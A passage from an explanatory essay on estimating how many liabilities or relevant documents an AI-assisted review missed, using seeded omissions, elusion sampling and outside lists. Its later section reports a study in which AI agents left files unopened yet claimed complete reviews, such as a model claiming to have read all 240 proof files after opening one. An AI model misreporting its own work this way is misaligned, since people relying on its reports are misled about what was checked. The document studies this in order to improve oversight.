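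Adding something to the data room instead can be simpler. After the report is finished, a lawyer writes an invented guarantee into an annex in a copy of the data room, so the report can't contain any trace of it. The lawyer may also have to adjust the board minutes and the bank's letters so that the guarantee doesn't look out of place.

Removing one or two items from each of many copies is a better test than removing 20 from one, because models in the deleted-lines test tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. A second search can be measured without deletions because it never sees the report. In the earlier example, it found 28 of the report's 40 liabilities, or 70%, which is also the recall that a capture–recapture estimate assumes for it.

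Suppose a critic finds 12 of 20 seeded omissions. Its measured recall is 60%, but 20 is a small number. A standard way to calculate the margin of error is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.6, n = 20 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If the critic found 60 of 100 seeds, the interval would run from 50% to 69%. The formula treats the seeds as independent, but the buyer learns less from 20 guarantees in similar loan agreements than from 20 unrelated liabilities.

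The measured recall also gives a rough estimate of how many omissions the critic missed. If this critic finds three genuine omissions in the real report, the report probably had about 3/0.6 = 5, so about two remain unfound. Using the ends of the interval for recall gives between one and five. The true range is wider, because the critic could by chance have found two or four omissions instead of three.

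### Why seeds tend to be too easy

This estimate assumes that seeded omissions are as hard to find as real ones. If the seeds come from the report itself, they are liabilities that a model has already found once. Consider again the company with 50 liabilities, half in the main text of contracts and half in annexes, where a searcher misses 10% of the first group and 70% of the second. If the critic has the same weaknesses as the writer, the averages are

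| | In the main text | In annexes | Share the critic finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liabilities in the report, which could serve as seeds | 22.5 | 7.5 | 75% |
| Liabilities missing from the report | 2.5 | 17.5 | 37.5% |

The seeds would make the critic look twice as good as it is.

Something similar may explain why an AI review system in an October 2026 study caught a much larger share of planted errors than of real ones, although the study didn't test for omissions. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in copies of 257 AI conference papers. Their own review system, running on Claude Sonnet 4, caught more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claims. When they gave it papers that had been withdrawn because of real errors, it identified the exact error in 16%, or a similar problem in 26%. The two results aren't directly comparable,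 because most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics and the system was designed for machine learning. But Teo and colleagues also suggest that synthetic errors may be easier to detect. In a small audit, human raters found that a third of the planted passages didn't fit smoothly with the sentences around them.

Seeds that look realistic can still be unrepresentative. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people mistook 84% of model-written programs for students' work and rated the models' errors as more plausible than real ones. But two textbook kinds of mistake accounted for 68% of the models' programs, while the students' errors were much more varied. A model asked to choose liabilities to remove might keep choosing lawsuits and pension shortfalls. Criteria written by a model can have the same fault. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko,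 Goh and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct this by having a model write an answer that meets every criterion so far, then asking a separate reviewer what the answer still lacks. The buyer could use this method to find new categories of seed, but a related reviewer may overlook the same categories.

Even quality control can make seeds easier to catch. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, planted defects in collections of files and first checked that a model reported each defect when it saw only the relevant files, and stopped reporting it once they had repaired it. These checks expose badly made seeds, but the first also rejects any seed that the model can't recognise. For example, a seed that depends on a binding comfort letter would never reach the test if the model took the letter for a formality. A lawyer should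 therefore decide whether a seed is fair.

The buyer can look for harder seeds in three places:

- Its own past deals, where some liabilities came to light only after the purchase. These are real omissions, though the sample leaves out any that never surfaced.
- Specialists. A pensions lawyer can describe a liability that generalists tend to overlook, preferably before seeing what any model found.
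- Litigation. A buyer who sues a seller over an undisclosed debt has to describe the debt, and the court papers may identify the document that mentioned it. The tester should change the names and amounts, because a model may have read about the case in training.

None of the studies here tested seeds from these sources, so it is unknown how much harder they are to find. It makes sense to report recall separately for each source. If a critic finds 8 of 10 seeds from earlier reports and 4 of 10 late discoveries, its overall recall is 60%, but the 40% for late discoveries is probably the better guide to real omissions.

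### Unaltered reports

The buyer should also run the check on the unaltered copy of each report. A critic that reports the guarantee missing from both copies is guessing. The buyer can also use the number of false alarms per unaltered report to estimate how much of the judge's time each real check will take. Getting no false alarms on ten unaltered reports is encouraging, but the true share of reports that trigger one could still be as high as 26%.

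The judge still has to check each claim about an unaltered report, since it may name a real gap.

These controls can also be too easy. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), two people decided which papers to include. The researchers mixed in 143 papers on unrelated subjects, and the process excluded all of them, although 39 had to go to a third person first. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this measures mistakes only in obvious cases. A better control for the due diligence critic would be a company whose bank has released a guarantee, or one with a €200,000 claim, just below the threshold.

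### Sampling what the searches rejected

Lawyers use a test that needs no seeds. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents, often from a collection too large to read in full. To check what their search missed, lawyers read a random sample of the documents it did not select. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* calls this an *elusion test*. The elusion rate is the share of the sample that turns out to be relevant.

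Suppose that a search sets aside 20,000 documents, and a lawyer reads 300 of them at random and finds nothing relevant. If 1% of the pool were relevant, there would be only a 5% chance of drawing 300 documents without a single relevant one (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So the lawyer can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% is relevant, but 1% of 20,000 is 200 documents. For a sample of n documents with no relevant ones, and an accepted risk of error α, the general formula is

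highest plausible share = 1 − α^(1/n)

In a patent dispute over a cooling fan worn around the neck, one company had set aside 590,706 documents. The company sampled 2,397 of them and found two that were relevant, according to the decision published on FindLaw. That is less than 0.1% of the sample, but it implies about 490 relevant documents among all those set aside, with a 95% interval from about 60 to 1,800.

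The sample was almost exactly the size that lawyers customarily use. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces the custom to a calculation that 2,399 documents are enough to estimate the elusion rate to within two percentage points. Two percentage points of this pool is almost 12,000 documents, so that margin is of little use here. The count of relevant documents in the sample is much more informative.

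#### Why the sample must come from outside

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that checking only what a search selected cannot put an upper limit on how much it missed. Someone who reads only the selected documents has the same evidence whether none or all of the rejected ones are relevant.

They also show that the amount of reading rises quickly as the buyer asks for more certainty. Any valid test that rules out m missed documents in a pool of N requires reading a number of documents roughly proportional to N/m. In the pool of 20,000, ruling out 200 missed documents requires reading about 300. Being 95% confident that no relevant document remains requires reading 19,000. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect a search that failed badly, but not to confirm that nothing was missed.

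A search can have a low elusion rate and still have low recall. If it found 100 relevant documents but may have missed up to 200 others, its recall could be as low as 33%.

#### Documents that someone read and rejected

It matters which documents go into the pool. In the account of the law firm Sidley, it includes documents that no search term matched as well as those that reviewers read and rejected. Some elusion tests sample only documents that nobody read. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest shows what this can hide with an invented collection of five million documents:

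| Documents | Number | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and accepted | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Read and rejected | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

Testing only the unread documents would give a recall of 250,000/330,000, or 76%. Using all three samples gives 225,000/605,000, or 37%. A reviewer had read most of the missing documents and marked them irrelevant.

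Forrest works for an e-discovery company and has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. But a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, which ACEDS quotes, found a similar gap in a real case. Recall was estimated at 100% from a sample of the documents the software discarded, but at 64% from a sample of the whole collection. Courts in two large American cases have also refused to accept a sample of unread documents on its own.

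The documents from which the model listed no liability are the buyer's equivalent of the rejected documents. They probably make up most of the data room, so the buyer should sample them too. If a keyword filter chose which documents the model would read, the buyer should also sample the documents the filter removed. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) defines recall over the whole effort and criticises vendors who would test only the software. If a filter keeps half of the relevant documents and the model finds 70% of those, the overall recall is 35%.

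#### Who reads the sample

The calculation assumes that the reader recognises every relevant document. If the reader would notice only half of them, finding none in a sample of 300 means that up to 2% of the rejected documents could be relevant, instead of 1%. The reader should therefore be a lawyer rather than a model that may miss the same documents as the searcher. Mixing in some documents that the search accepted also helps, because a reader who knows that every document was rejected may expect to find nothing.

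If the sample turns up a missed guarantee, the buyer will want to improve the search. The buyer then needs a fresh sample to test whether the new search works, because they used the old sample to design it.

The test works only for a pool that someone can list, such as the indexed files in a data room or the rejected search results from a literature review. Nobody can draw a random sample of side agreements that the seller never uploaded, or of papers that no database returned.

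### Comparing with an outside list

To check for items outside any such pool, the buyer can look for a list that someone else made for another purpose. *TaxoBench*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses the reference lists of published surveys in this way.

*Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (Sahu, Charlin and Pal, May 2026) examined whether papers' reference lists are a good enough standard for evaluating literature searches. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B rated how relevant the citations in 250 computer science papers were to each paper's topic. It rated only 51% of them as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% and 88% for equally long lists from the two best AI rankers. The papers' authors were also about two and a half times as likely as those rankers to choose their own or a co-author's work.

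This doesn't prove that the AI lists were better. The judge was a single model given only the title and abstract of each cited paper, and nobody compared its ratings with human ones. Many low-rated citations were to standard methods and software, which authors have good reason to credit. But the result does mean that a search can miss many of the cited papers without omitting anything material, or find them all and still omit relevant work that the authors never cited.

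An outside list is more useful as a source of candidates. Lin and colleagues used it this way to look for gaps in their own survey, and combined three checks:

- They collected the papers cited in the two most similar surveys and kept the 83 that met their criteria. Their own survey already covered 79, or 95%. They call this relative recall, because a paper that all three surveys missed would not affect it.
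- They carried out a *known-item search*, which tests whether a collection contains items that someone has found by another route. Four web searches of an archive they had not searched directly turned up ten qualifying papers, of which the survey already covered eight. The 95% interval for eight out of ten runs from 49% to 94%.
- They searched again on three topics where the survey had found little, using queries written without the survey's own category names. One topic was whether a small model keeps a larger model's sense of uncertainty when it learns from that model. They found a paper that contradicted the broad claim that nobody had worked on this, and narrowed their claim.

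The last check is the most instructive, since a topic can seem unstudied only because researchers use other words for it. But Lin and colleagues warn that they developed their original search terms and categories together, so both may have the same gaps.

Before sharing the report, the buyer could ask the company's finance director, insurer and main lender each to list the largest liabilities they know of. If the report includes nine of the ten they name, that is only mildly reassuring, because people tend to name the best-known ones. The missing tenth is evidence of a gap in the search, and the buyer should ask why the search missed it.

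### Checking what the models opened

A coverage record makes all of these tests easier to interpret, but the record has to come from the software's log, not the model's own account. In the September 2026 study by Smyth and colleagues, 12 models worked as agents on five file-review tasks, such as vetting mathematical proofs or checking whether payment software was ready for release. The researchers counted a file as opened if at least one line found only in that file reached the agent. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80% of those incomplete runs, it either falsely claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

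In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 240 files of proofs to review. It wrote that it had "cross-checked the 240 lemma files" against the minutes of a review meeting, but the log showed that it had never opened 219 of them. It missed all three planted errors. Smyth and colleagues classed this as an undisclosed gap rather than a false claim because "cross-checked" doesn't strictly mean "read", but a buyer would hardly notice the difference. On the same task, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one file and claimed to have read all 240 in full.

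The log also helps explain why a check missed something. Agents reported 83% of the planted defects when they had seen all the relevant lines, and 2% when they had not. Their performance also varied with how they described their work:

| What the agent did | Planted defects it missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 42% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 58% |
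| Left files unopened and admitted it | 77% |

The agents that admitted a gap missed the most, partly because more of their runs were on the proofs, where defects were especially hard to spot. But their readers at least knew where to look next. For example, after reading 74 proofs line by line, Claude Opus 5 named the 113 unread files in one folder as the main gap in its review.

Opening every file did not guarantee that an agent would notice an error. Some agents that approved a faulty proof had described the faulty step in its correct form, as if they had read the proof they expected. A model could likewise summarise the usual harmless wording of a comfort letter instead of the letter's actual wording.

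Telling agents to divide the work among helper agents raised the average share of files opened from 87% to 97%, and the share of defects reported from 50% to 70%. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share with misleading accounts rose from 81% to 94%. The tasks were designed to demand thorough reading, so these rates may not apply to simpler work, but they are a good reason to log the text that reaches the model. The log should show how much of each document the model received, because a file counts as opened even if the model received only one line.

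### A model statement

The buyer's team can put these results into a short statement at the front of the due diligence report. With invented figures, it might read:

> We searched a data room of 3,000 documents for obligations that could cost the company more than €250,000 within five years. Model A read the documents one by one and listed 40 liabilities. Model B, from another developer, worked outwards from the loan agreements without seeing that list and found 35, of which 28 were also on Model A's list. Model C compared the combined list of 47 with the data room and named 11 possible omissions. A lawyer confirmed three, bringing the total to 50. We had tested Model C on 20 seeded omissions, and it found 8 of 10 from earlier reports and 4 of 10 that were discovered only after earlier purchases, an overall recall of 60% (95% interval 39% to 78%). It also raised an average of seven false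 alarms on ten unaltered reports. The overlap between Models A and B suggests that they both missed about three liabilities, and Model C may have found all of them. The seeded test suggests that two to five remain. Both estimates assume that the remaining liabilities are no harder to find than those used to make the estimates, and both are too low if the models tend to miss the same liabilities. The software log shows that at least one model received the full text of 2,950 documents. The models found no liabilities in 2,800 of these, and neither did a lawyer who read a random sample of 300 of the 2,800, so we can be 95% confident that no more than 26 of the 2,800 contain one. Nobody read the other 50 documents, which need a password. We did not ask the lenders which guarantees they hold, and no method covered agreements outside the data room.

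The sample allows for more missing liabilities than the two estimates do because it requires fewer assumptions about why the models missed them. The last paragraph is the easiest to act on. The buyer should ask the seller for the passwords and write to the lenders before paying for a fourth model.
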